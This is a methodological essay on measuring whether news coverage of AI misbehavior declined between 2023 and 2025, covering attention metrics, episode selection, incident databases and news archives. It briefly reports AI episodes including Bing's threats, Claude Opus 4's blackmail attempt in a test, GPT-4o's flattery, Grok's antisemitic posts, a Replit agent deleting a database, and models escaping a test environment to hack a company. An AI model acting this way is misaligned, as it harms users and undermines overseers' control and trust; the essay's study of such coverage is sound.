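# Measuring whether news coverage of AI misbehavior declined from 2023 to 2025

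## The claim of declining attention and four ways to measure it

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, journalists and users have steadily reported cases of AI systems doing something harmful, unintended or embarrassing. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened some of its early users. In 2025, a chatbot called itself MechaHitler, and other models tried to blackmail their operators in laboratory tests. An episode is one such publicly reported case, with a start date and a rule for which articles belong to it. Some people think the press and public reacted less to each new episode between 2023 and 2025. They usually attribute this to habituation, which means reacting less to an episode because similar ones came before it.

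The clearest statement of the idea is *The Lemoine Effect*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. According to the page, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, others rightly dismiss it, and society then finds it hard to take up the same alarm once the technology has improved. A companion page from August 2025, *Will there be warning shots?*, describes the response to the warning signs so far as "a collective shrug" and predicts that when AIs try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". The essay *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* describes a similar pattern with Microsoft's Sydney chatbot. People found its threats funny because it could not carry them out,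 Microsoft patched the behavior, and when a 2024 model could produce the same persona, people showed little interest. None of these texts includes a count of articles, searches or posts.

The question matters most to people who expect minor AI failures to prompt a response before a major one. They call such a failure a warning shot. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this as a public display of misalignment (an AI system acting against its makers' intentions) that stops short of threatening human survival. The post argues that governments mostly react to events, so pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight may be open to discussion only after a concrete incident. For that to happen, people have to notice the incident. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists suddenness and surprise among the conditions for an effective warning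 shot, and calls the alternative, in which people grow used to each small step, "frog boiling". If attention per episode is falling, minor failures may be weakening the reaction that a serious one would need. *Warning shots*, a post from 2026, is more hopeful. It attributes inaction to inattention and misunderstanding, and predicts that even fairly harmless incidents will help. But attention may not be enough. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that people must already understand what an event means before it can move them.

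### The claim in testable form

The claim to test is this: for episodes of equal severity, attention was lower in 2025 than in 2023. Let *A* stand for the attention one episode receives within a fixed number of days, and *s* for its severity, a score for the harm it did or could have done. Then the claim is that

average *A* at severity *s* in 2025 < average *A* at severity *s* in 2023

for the levels of severity that occur in both years.

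A later case shows why the measurement has to account for severity. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed-off test environment and hacked the start-up Hugging Face, without specific instructions to do so. The disclosure made international headlines (The National, 2026), and a member of the US Congress called it "extremely alarming". In the Fortune article *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked whether it would finally lead to regulation. This reaction counts against the bluntest form of the prediction, that an AI escape would not be news. It is much weaker evidence about habituation, because the earlier escape attempts took place in contrived laboratory scenarios and this one reached another company's systems. A graver event can draw a large reaction even if the reaction to events of any given severity is shrinking.

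Researchers face the same problem with other repeated news events. PoliSciData's *If It Bleeds, It Leads, but for How Long?* proposes a test for mass shootings that explains the amount of coverage by the number of victims, whether the gunman died, whether he knew the victims, and the year. If coverage falls with the year while the other factors stay fixed, the press is losing interest in comparable shootings. The number of dead and injured provides a measure of a shooting's severity, but many AI episodes injured nobody, so an analyst has to construct a severity score first.

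Confirming a decline would not show what caused it. One possible cause is habituation. In psychology, the review *Habituation to pain* defines this as a drop in response that results from repeated stimulation. The standard definition excludes drops caused by tired senses or muscles, and the response recovers over time. If habituation explains the decline in news coverage, attention should drop when similar episodes follow each other closely and recover at least partly after a quiet stretch. A decline that continued at the same pace through quiet months would point to some other cause.

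### Four quantities that can move in different directions

"Attention to AI misbehavior" can mean at least four things. Total attention is all the coverage, searches or posts about a period's episodes combined. Attention per episode is the amount one episode receives within a fixed number of days; for a whole year, analysts usually report the average. Share of AI news is coverage of AI misbehavior divided by all coverage of AI in the same outlets and period. Share per episode is that share divided by the number of episodes.

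The figures below are invented. Suppose that 2023 had 10 episodes and 20,000 articles on AI, of which 1,000 were about those episodes, and that 2025 had 30 episodes and 80,000 articles on AI, of which 2,400 were about that year's episodes. For simplicity, every article about an episode falls inside that episode's window.

| Quantity (invented figures) | Calculation | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
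| Total attention | articles about episodes | 1,000 | 2,400 | 2.4 times as high |
| Attention per episode | articles ÷ episodes | 100 | 80 | down 20% |
| Share of AI news | articles ÷ all AI articles | 5% | 3% | down 40% |
| Share per episode | share ÷ episodes | 0.5% | 0.1% | down 80% |

One writer could report that attention more than doubled and another that it fell by four fifths, both using data from the same two years and without making an arithmetic mistake.

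Habituation is a change in the reaction to a single episode, so the relevant measure is attention per episode. Total attention and share of AI news also depend on the number of episodes. If each of the 30 episodes in 2025 had drawn 100 articles, the same as in 2023, total attention would have tripled to 3,000 articles and the share of AI news would still have dropped from 5% to 3.75%, with no change in the reaction to any episode. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with counts of harm, where the raw number of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely AI is used, and how often harm occurs per use.

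Share per episode corrects attention per episode for the growth of AI news. The correction assumes that, if editors' interest had stayed the same, articles per episode would have grown in proportion to articles on AI. That is plausible if the 60,000 additional articles came from newly hired AI reporters, who could also have covered the episodes, but much less plausible if they were market reports on chip makers, which would have appeared regardless of what chatbots did. In the invented example, editors' interest fell by 20% if growth in AI news would not have raised coverage of an episode at all, by 80% if it would have raised coverage in full proportion, and by something in between if the effect would have been partial.

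### Press attention, public attention and concern

Article counts measure press attention, meaning what editors publish, but not public attention, meaning what people read, search for and post. The two influence each other. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on the long-standing view in communication research that news media set the public agenda, and cites evidence that coverage shapes opinion. Few people witness a mass shooting, so *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans’ engagement with gun policy* treats national coverage as the main way people elsewhere learn of one. AI episodes can also spread without the press, because any user can post a screenshot of a chatbot's reply. The Sydney episode spread through tweets, Reddit comments and screenshots as well as articles. Press attention could therefore fall while public attention held steady, or the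 reverse, so a test of the claim needs to measure both.

Researchers who study public attention usually define it as something they can count. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for patterns in what whole populations consume and discuss, and distinguishes this from the psychological sense of one person's allocation of mental effort. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also measures attention across a population, using Google Trends, Google's index of search interest. Because that paper aims to estimate the underlying risk from AI, it treats public attention as a distortion to remove from the incident counts, whereas testing the habituation claim requires measuring attention itself.

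Concern is distinct from both kinds of attention, and measuring it means asking people, as the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey does. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports from that survey that many Americans worried about the pace of AI development. People can pay attention without being concerned, as when they widely shared Sydney's threats as memes with little sign of fear. They can also be concerned but pay little attention, because someone who has concluded that AI systems are unreliable has little reason to read about one more failure. Someone who has concluded that the worry is silly also has little reason to read about it, so a drop in clicks could come from either group. The Lemoine effect is a claim about the second group, and coverage data alone cannot confirm it.

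Emotional reactions can also fade separately from attention. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* defines desensitization as a reduction in thoughts, feelings and bodily responses after repeated exposure. It cites an analysis of Twitter messages from a region of Mexico, where expressions of negative emotion declined while violence was rising. People there were still posting, so a count of posts would not have detected the change in tone.

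### Peak, total and duration

An analyst can measure the rise and fall of a single episode's daily coverage in three ways. The peak is the highest count on any one day. The total is the sum over a fixed window, such as the first seven days. The duration is the time that coverage stays at or above a stated level. In another invented example, one episode draws 40, 30, 20 and 10 articles on its first four days and a second draws 40, 25, 10 and 5, with none afterwards for either. Both peak at 40, but their seven-day totals are 100 and 80. If the stated level is ten articles a day, the first lasts four days and the second three.

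Studies of repeated events measure different features of coverage. The Trace (2018) compared news about gun control after the Parkland school shooting with news after seven other deadly shootings since 2013. On average, this coverage peaked at about two percent of all articles within a few days and was close to its baseline after about two weeks. After Parkland, it peaked at four percent. *Public mass shootings cause large surges* instead used a total, the proportion of coverage in 50 leading American outlets that mentioned "mass shooting" during the week after each attack. A one-week window counts articles over the same length of time for every event, but it misses any coverage in the second week.

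The choice of measure can determine whether attention appears to decline. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that the average time a hashtag stayed among the 50 most used on Twitter fell by about a third, from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016, while the average height of the peaks hardly changed. Anyone comparing only peaks would have reported stable attention. *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo* followed COVID-19 hashtags on the platform's list of top searches from the end of December 2019. Their average highest rank began to fall almost at once, but their average duration reached a second high on 22 January before its long decline. The study attributes the falling ranks to a growing number of COVID-19 hashtags on a list with limited places, which need not mean that people were losing interest in the subject.

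Fading attention within one story also differs from fading attention across stories. *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007) analyzed a million users of Digg, a website whose users chose its news, and found that attention to a story decays as its novelty wears off. The paper calls this habituation too, but it happens to the first episode of a series as much as to the thirtieth. The claim about AI misbehavior is that later episodes get less attention than earlier ones at every stage of the story.

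### Rival explanations of a fall

If attention per episode did fall from 2023 to 2025, at least five things other than habituation could have caused it, alone or together.

The episodes in 2025 may have been milder. In the invented example, 10 of the 30 episodes in 2025 might have been as serious as those in 2023 and drawn 100 articles each, while the other 20 were milder and drew 70 each. The total would be 2,400 articles, or an average of 80 per episode. This would account for the whole 20% decline, even though serious episodes drew as much coverage as in 2023.

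A change in which episodes were selected could produce the same figures. The 20 lesser episodes may have had counterparts in 2023 that nobody listed. This problem could affect any sample from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports on AI failures. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the database's incidents for 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. The mix of subjects can also shift. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that some themes gained in relative coverage and others lost.

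More AI news may have crowded out episodes of AI misbehavior, since newsrooms have limited reporters and prominent space. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. News cycles may also have sped up for every subject, as the turnover of hashtags did on Twitter. AI episodes would then get fewer days of coverage, as would floods and elections.

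Finally, the instrument that produced the count (the database, search tool or tracker) may have changed. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute a dip in the AI Incident Database's reports in 2022 to limits in data collection rather than to a true decline in incidents. A constant flaw does little harm to a comparison. A database that misses half of all articles in both years still gives the correct ratio between them, but one that misses a quarter in 2023 and half in 2025 shows a fall of one third even if coverage stayed the same.

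All five can also work in the other direction. If the 2025 episodes were more serious than the 2023 ones, or the database had improved, article counts could hold steady even as the reaction to a given kind of failure weakened.

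## Choosing which episodes to compare

Testing the claim requires a list of episodes for each year. Most people would start with the ones they remember, and these seven are among the most commonly cited.

| Date | System | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot | It threatened some of its early users |
| February 2024 | Google's Gemini | It drew historical figures with the wrong race |
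| May 2024 | Google's AI Overviews | It displayed absurd advice above search results |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | It flattered users and fueled their doubts and anger |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | It attempted blackmail in a fictional test |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok | It posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler |
| July 2025 | Replit's coding agent | It deleted a user's database |

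The list has one case from 2023, two from 2024 and four from a four-month period in 2025. AI systems may have failed more often in 2025, but memory alone could produce the same pattern. People remember Bing's threats because newspapers wrote so much about them, and they have mostly forgotten the lesser failures of that winter. The lesser failures of 2025 are more recent, so people still mention more of them. Anyone who uses such a list compares the biggest stories of 2023 with a mix of big and middling stories from 2025.

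Choosing episodes from memory can make coverage appear to decline if the writer remembers more of the smaller episodes from the later year. Suppose that 2023 and 2025 each had 20 episodes, and that in both years two of them drew 200 articles each, six drew 50 and twelve drew 5. A writer who remembers the top two from 2023 and the top eight from 2025 would compare an average of 200 articles with an average of 87.5, and would wrongly conclude that coverage per episode had fallen by more than half.

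Actual coverage is very uneven too. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used a copy of the AI Incident Database from 10 March 2025, which held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents. That is an average of about five reports per incident, but individual incidents had anywhere from one to 58. Famous cases therefore give little idea of how much coverage a typical incident receives.

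Choosing episodes by how much coverage they received can also hide a decline. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, suggests that as AI becomes routine, individual incidents may attract less coverage and more of them may go unrecorded. Suppose 2023 had five episodes with 100 articles each and five with 10 each, and comparable episodes in 2025 drew half as many, 50 and 5. If an episode needs at least eight articles to be included, the five smaller episodes from 2025 are left out. The average then falls from 55 articles to 50, a drop of only 9%, even though coverage of comparable episodes fell by half.

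### Writing the rule before counting

The alternative is to write down an inclusion rule, apply it to both years, and only then count articles. Mengesha and colleagues provide a format for such rules, inspired by one that medical researchers use to frame clinical questions. It combines a subject (S), an opportunity for harm (O), a risk event to count (R) and a timeframe (T) into the question "Among S that O, how many R per T?" The subjects can be people, systems, conversations or deployments. The paper's main example is about chatbots' replies to users who mention self-harm.

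A question for chatbot misbehavior could read as follows:

> In how many publicly reported cases did a chatbot that a company had opened to the public in the United States (S) for written conversations (O) threaten a person or express hatred of a group without an explicit request (R), per calendar year (T)?

In the selection rule, "opened to members of the public" has to cover limited previews, because Microsoft first released the new Bing as one. The phrase "explicit request" matters because Microsoft said Bing could be "prompted/provoked" into unhelpful replies in sessions of 15 or more questions, as GeekWire reported at the time. A case still qualifies if the user provoked the chatbot into making a threat, as long as the user didn't ask it to write one.

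Only two of the seven cases in the table, Bing and Grok, clearly qualify. Gemini's images, the search answers, the flattery and the deleted database involved neither threats nor hatred. Claude's blackmail attempt was a threat, but it happened in a test before the public had access to the model. Mengesha and colleagues call a case a partial match if it meets only some of the conditions, and they treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may be too narrow. An analyst could widen R to include any output that the company later called a mistake, which would bring in Gemini's images and GPT-4o's flattery. The analyst has to make this change before anyone looks at the article counts, because otherwise they could keep adjusting the rule until it gives the expected answer.

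Two studies of AI harms show how to apply a rule consistently. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) went through two public collections of incidents by hand and kept the 499 in which a generative AI system was at fault. Two of the researchers practiced their classification scheme on a random tenth of these, classified the rest independently, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) wrote their coding instructions in advance and had a language model apply them to 9,001 incidents. On a sample of 100, the model's labels agreed with a human coder's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A study of attention should also hide from coders how many articles each case received.

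### Six filters between a failure and a list

Even a good selection rule can only choose from recorded cases. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. A filter affects the comparison only if it changed between 2023 and 2025, and several probably did.

Detection means that the harm occurs and someone can notice it. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, so many more people could have noticed a strange reply by the end of the period. Attribution means recognizing the harm as a failure of AI. From 2024 on, news stories and lawsuits linked several suicides to long conversations with chatbots, which gave families and reporters a reason to check chat histories they might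 have ignored earlier.

An episode can be recorded only if evidence of it survives. Users could take screenshots in both 2023 and 2025, so this requirement may have changed little for public chatbots. However, companies' published test reports added evidence of behavior that no customer had seen.

An episode is disclosed only if the evidence reaches someone who will report it. New reporting laws could have had little effect on public lists of episodes by the end of 2025. Under the European Union's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to authorities that have no mandate to publish them. California's law, signed in September 2025, applies to a handful of developers and covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, also without public disclosure. New York's law takes effect in 2027.

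Capture, the step where a database picks up a report, can depend on very few people. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. If one of them had more or less free time in a given year, that year's list could change noticeably.

The last filter is whether the case fits the database's definition of an incident, and definitions can also change. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) announced in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database would align its category for potential harms with the OECD's.

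Growth in users and greater awareness of AI failures would both have let more minor cases through by 2025, while the news media's preference for novelty would have kept some out. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that databases built on news reports favor incidents that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful, so a database that readily included the first chatbot to insult its users may omit the fifth. The largest stories would probably get through in any year. Mengesha and colleagues' example of a case likely to be included is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a statement from the company. Any change in the filters would therefore mostly affect the smaller episodes, which strongly influence the average.

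### How minor episodes lower the average

Suppose that 2023 had 10 episodes with 100 articles each, and that 2025 had 10 equally serious episodes, also with 100 articles each, plus 30 minor ones with 10 each. The total for 2025 is 1,000 + 300 = 1,300 articles, or an average of 1,300 ÷ 40 = 32.5 per episode. The average fell by about two thirds because the mix of episodes changed (a composition effect), even though no kind of episode lost coverage.

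| Measure (invented figures) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total articles | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Mean per episode | 100 | 32.5 |
| Median per episode | 100 | 10 |
| Mean of the ten most covered episodes | 100 | 100 |

The median, often a good remedy for skewed data, does even worse here than the mean, because most of the 2025 episodes are minor.

One remedy is to use the same severity threshold in both years. If it excludes the 30 minor episodes, the average is 100 in each year. The threshold has to describe the harm, not the reaction to it. A rule that includes episodes in which the company withdrew the product would select episodes partly by how much attention they received. Google, for example, paused Gemini's image tool amid a wave of public criticism, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Requiring that someone was injured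 or lost money or data avoids that problem and would keep the Replit case, but it would exclude most of the other famous episodes.

Another remedy is to compare only the most covered episodes in each year, taking either a fixed number, such as the top ten, or a fixed share, such as the top quarter. In the example above, the top quarter of the 2025 episodes is exactly the 10 serious ones. If the list had gained 300 minor episodes instead of 30, the top quarter would contain 77 or 78 episodes, most of them minor, and its average would fall sharply. The ten most covered episodes would still average 100.

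A fixed number has the opposite weakness. The top ten episodes will tend to draw more coverage in a year with a larger number of serious episodes, even if editors' interest has not changed, just as the ten tallest people in a crowd of 400 are usually taller than the ten tallest in a crowd of 40. An analyst can report both versions and check whether they agree. Neither can detect habituation that affects only middling episodes, which editors may be freest to ignore.

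### Sampling from outside the news

Researchers can also draw the list from sources other than news and then look up how much coverage each case received. Such a list can include cases that drew no articles, which a list built from news reports omits. If press interest was falling, the share of cases with no coverage should have risen.

Company filings are a poor source of episodes to compare. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that would matter to investors, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies themselves had reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. OpenAI, Anthropic and X were not in the sample because they are private. The paper also cites a count by The Conference Board, a business research group, in which the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. A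 list drawn from these filings could therefore grow sharply without any increase in failures.

Court records are more promising for serious harms. Agarwal and Nene describe an AI Litigation Database that follows cases from complaint to verdict. But a lawsuit requires a plaintiff with a claim and the money to pursue it, and a user insulted by a chatbot has little basis for a suit. Lawsuits also tend to be filed some time after the episode, so court records will undercount episodes from the most recent year.

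System cards, the reports developers publish about their tests of new models, are the best source for episodes of laboratory behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a wide range of pre-release safety tests. An analyst could list every kind of misbehavior in such cards, including the many kinds that reporters did not cover, and count the articles about each. The main difficulty is that developers decide what to test and publish. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic had released its models with a full safety report, unlike some other leading companies. Anthropic also revised the card in July and September 2025, so the list should come from the version that reporters had at the time.

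### Where an episode begins and ends

An article count also depends on the day counting starts, and GPT-4o's flattery has several plausible start dates. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April and published a long explanation on 2 May. A seven-day count starting on 24 April ends on 30 April and misses any coverage of the explanation, while one starting on 28 April includes coverage through 4 May.

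A product's release date is a particularly bad start date. Microsoft introduced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 but did not respond to the chatbot's strange conversations until 15 February, and the New York Times column that made them famous appeared the next morning. A seven-day window from the launch would have closed on 13 February. Google's image tool had been available for three weeks when the company apologized on 23 February 2024 in Raghavan's *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Grok's failure unfolded much faster. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI changed the chatbot's instructions over the 4 July weekend, the antisemitic posts peaked on 8 July, and the company apologized late that Friday. Counting from the release would discard most coverage of the two older cases while keeping most of Grok's, which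 could conceal a real decline. A better start date is the day the behavior first became public, whoever revealed it.

The date in an incident database is no substitute for an episode's actual date. In cases where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when a harm began and when a database dated it, the database date was a median of 117 days later. A window that opened so late would miss the initial coverage, and an episode from mid-September would move into the following year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* deals with the same lag by estimating how long reports usually take and reconstructing the original timing. That works for monthly totals of incidents, but an analyst setting a window around a single episode has to look up the actual date.

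Some harms have no clear start date. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use or when the harm ended. Li and colleagues point out that databases of single events tend to miss harms that build up over months or years. A test based on fixed windows must exclude such cases, so its result applies only to sudden, visible failures.

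**Second waves.** An episode can return to the news when someone files a lawsuit or a regulator opens an investigation. Allmendinger and colleagues treat these later developments as part of the original incident, so one failure isn't counted as three episodes. But if the analyst adds up all the articles ever written about each episode, attention will appear to decline just because older episodes have had more time to accumulate coverage. By the end of 2025, an episode from early 2023 had had almost three years to produce lawsuits, verdicts and anniversary articles, while one from July 2025 had had less than six months. Counting articles over the same length of time for each episode removes this bias. The analyst can report later waves separately, also over equal periods. If a lawsuit first reveals a failure, the episode starts on the filing date.

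**Laboratory tests.** Laboratory tests are best kept in a separate series from failures of released products. The table of remembered cases has no laboratory test before 2025, so in a single series a difference in how editors treat tests could look like a change over time. The blackmail by Claude Opus 4 took place in a test that Fortune called fictional and highly contrived. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, which includes a self-driving car that runs a red light without hitting anyone. It has a separate category, issues, for harms that have yet to occur or be detected, which the OECD calls hazards. The blackmail test fits better in that category because it put no real engineer at risk. Product launches can also affect coverage of a test. Anthropic released the model and the report on the same day, 22 May 2025, and some articles that mention the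 blackmail were mainly about the new model.

**Several failures of one product.** Google's AI Overviews gave many wrong answers in May 2024. Google's explanation, *AI Overviews*, traced a reply to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" to a satirical article, and advice such as using glue to keep cheese on pizza to jokes on discussion forums. SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024) dates the explanation to 30 May and treats the answers as one series of failures. Suppose 200 articles covered ten of these answers. Treating the answers as one episode gives an attention count of 200, whereas treating them as ten episodes with 20 articles each would lower the year's average and place an article that mentioned five of the answers in five episodes. Google also said many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including some with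 dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy. Articles about the fakes can reasonably count toward the episode because they show attention to the alleged failure, but a case that consists only of fakes is not an episode of AI misbehavior.

The AI Incident Database calls an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already listed. A study of attention can adapt this by merging failures that stem from the same release or update and become public within the same window. Under that rule the search answers are one episode, even though they had different technical causes. Grok's failures are harder to group. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, July 2025) describes four revealing incidents involving the chatbot. Those that followed different changes to the system, or that happened months apart, would count separately.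 They would still not be independent observations, because they share an owner, an audience and a group of reporters who already know the story. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gives a similar warning about its 1,331 incidents involving children, since one product can generate many of them. If the later Grok failures drew less coverage than the earlier ones, the press may have tired of Grok rather than of AI misbehavior in general.

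## Counting articles in news databases

Once an analyst has a list of episodes and a start date for each, they can count the coverage. They choose the outlets, write a query, set a time window, retrieve the matches, remove duplicates, read a sample by hand, and correct the total for the errors found in it. Those errors can differ between 2023 and 2025 because the databases, the news business and the vocabulary of AI reporting all changed.

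### What the databases hold

GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, is a free project that monitors online news around the world. Its event database converts news reports into coded events such as protests, and its Global Knowledge Graph lists the people, places and themes in each article. Its article search is the most useful part for counting coverage of an AI episode. According to the GDELT Project's *DOC 2.0 Updates*, the search reaches back to 1 January 2017, so it covers both 2023 and 2025.

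Most published checks of GDELT concern the event database. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (Klimin, 2026) reviews several. In one, only 21% of the records with valid links matched the events the researchers were looking for. Another found about 55% accuracy across key fields and about 20% redundancy. These figures don't apply to a word search, because it doesn't need software to decide what kind of event an article describes. One check of the Knowledge Graph, using 100 randomly selected articles, found that GDELT's software tended to assign themes even where there were none. Searching for words is therefore safer than searching for GDELT's theme labels. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* (Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues), which extracted protests in six European countries from GDELT, argues more generally that the size of such collections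 hides the long series of processing steps behind them.

GDELT also had an outage in mid-2025. *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) reports that the Knowledge Graph lacks 1,665 consecutive 15-minute files, from the evening of 14 June to the early hours of 2 July. Klimin rebuilt some of the missing records from web archives, but they amount to only about 14% of the expected volume and do not support exhaustive counts. An AI episode from late June 2025 would therefore probably appear to have received almost no coverage in GDELT. Grok's antisemitic posts peaked on 8 July, so a count starting that day avoids the gap, but a baseline from the previous two weeks would overlap it.

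Media Cloud is a free archive run by a non-profit group and two American universities. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive holds more than 1.8 billion stories and collects from about 26,000 active sources. A search returns the number of matching stories per day, their percentage of all stories from the selected outlets, and a list of links. For copyright reasons, it does not return the stories' text.

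The Media Cloud team replaced its old system in December 2023 and finished reprocessing the older stories in September 2025. Anyone who saved 2023 counts from the old system should therefore rerun the searches before comparing them with 2025. Even the new counts could fall because the archive collected fewer articles. Its story volume has declined since 2022, and the team is uncertain why. More websites may be blocking automated collection now that AI companies want their text, or fewer may be offering RSS feeds, the machine-readable lists of new articles that Media Cloud relies on.

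The other services charge for access. Klimin notes that Event Registry, which supplies the OECD's monitor, charges more for historical searches than for recent ones. Factiva, LexisNexis and ProQuest are licensed archives that many university libraries subscribe to. Their great advantage is that they can include paywalled newspapers. For example, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used ProQuest to obtain the full text of 44,803 opinion pieces published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between August 2022 and September 2025. However, a search is limited to the publications the archive includes, and permission to read articles doesn't always extend to processing them in bulk.

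| Database | Coverage | Article text | Duplicates | Risk when comparing 2023 with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | Online news worldwide | Links only | About 20% redundancy in the event database | Outage from 14 June to 2 July 2025 |
| Media Cloud | About 26,000 active online sources | Searchable but not released | One record per web address, so reprints remain | New system in December 2023; falling volume since 2022 |
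| Event Registry | Online news, for a fee | Available to paying users | Filter for duplicates | Outlets may join or leave |
| Factiva, LexisNexis, ProQuest | Licensed publications, including paywalled ones | Readable; bulk use depends on the license | Settings can group or hide near-identical articles | Licenses for individual titles may begin or end |

A licensed archive is best for a small number of episodes and a few dozen major newspapers, since the analyst can read every match. GDELT and Media Cloud are better for counting articles across hundreds of outlets.

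### Choosing the outlets

Outlets differ in what they report about AI, so a change in the source panel can look like a change in interest. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* shows how large the differences are. Its three researchers used GDELT to find English-language articles on AI from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, pick out the articles that described negative effects of AI and sort those effects into seven categories of risk. This left 12,385 articles. On 300 effects that the researchers had sorted by hand, the model achieved an average F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as a perfect score.)

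The discrimination and toxicity category, which would include a chatbot's hate speech, appeared in 25.9% of the Israeli articles, 20.2% of the American ones and 15.5% of the Indian ones. The category for safety failures and limitations of AI systems was most common in Israel, at 21.4%, and the United States, at 20.0%. Political differences within the United States were larger than the differences between countries. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones, although the right-leaning group contained fewer than 500 articles. Some right-leaning outlets wrote about Gemini's pictures of the American founding fathers as people of color, one of the seven famous episodes.

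Suppose a panel takes half of its articles on AI harms from right-leaning outlets and half from left-leaning ones. At the rates above, 30.5% of the articles would concern discrimination and toxicity. If several right-leaning outlets then block the database's software and their share of the panel falls to a quarter, the figure drops to 27.7%, a relative decline of 9%, even though no outlet has changed its coverage. Measured coverage of the Gemini episode could fall much more, because it may have depended more heavily on those outlets. Changes in the mix of countries can also distort results. A database that adds Indian outlets in 2025 will find more articles in total, but a smaller proportion of its articles on AI harms will be about hateful chatbots.

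The best protection is a fixed panel, meaning the same list of outlets for both years. An analyst can start with outlets that have articles in the database for every month from January 2023 to December 2025, then drop any with a sudden gap in total monthly output. The list should be final before anyone counts articles about an episode.

Two studies show what such panels can leave out. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, began with the 25 most visited English-language news sites and removed those that required a subscription. The remaining 18 included the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India but not the New York Times, whose column made the Bing chatbot's strange conversations famous. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) used ten technology outlets, such as Wired and The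 Verge, and took every article from their AI pages instead of searching for keywords. This method finds articles that a keyword list would miss, but it depends on how editors label articles, so an outlet's count would fall if it started filing chatbot scandals under politics.

Any fixed panel also misses outlets that opened after January 2023 or closed before the end of 2025. If readers and reporters moved from general newspapers to new AI newsletters, a fixed panel would show a decline even though coverage had only moved. Staff cuts at a newsroom can also lower the count without any habituation. An analyst can therefore run a second count with every outlet in the database. If only the fixed panel declines, either coverage has moved elsewhere or the database has added outlets, and listing the outlets that are new in 2025 will usually show which.

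### Writing the query and setting the window

For the Bing episode, an analyst could enter the following search in GDELT:

```
(sydney OR "bing chat" OR "new bing" OR "bing chatbot")
(microsoft OR openai)
(threatened OR threats OR unhinged OR hostile)
sourcelang:english

Start: 15 February 2023, 00:00
End:   21 February 2023, 23:59
```

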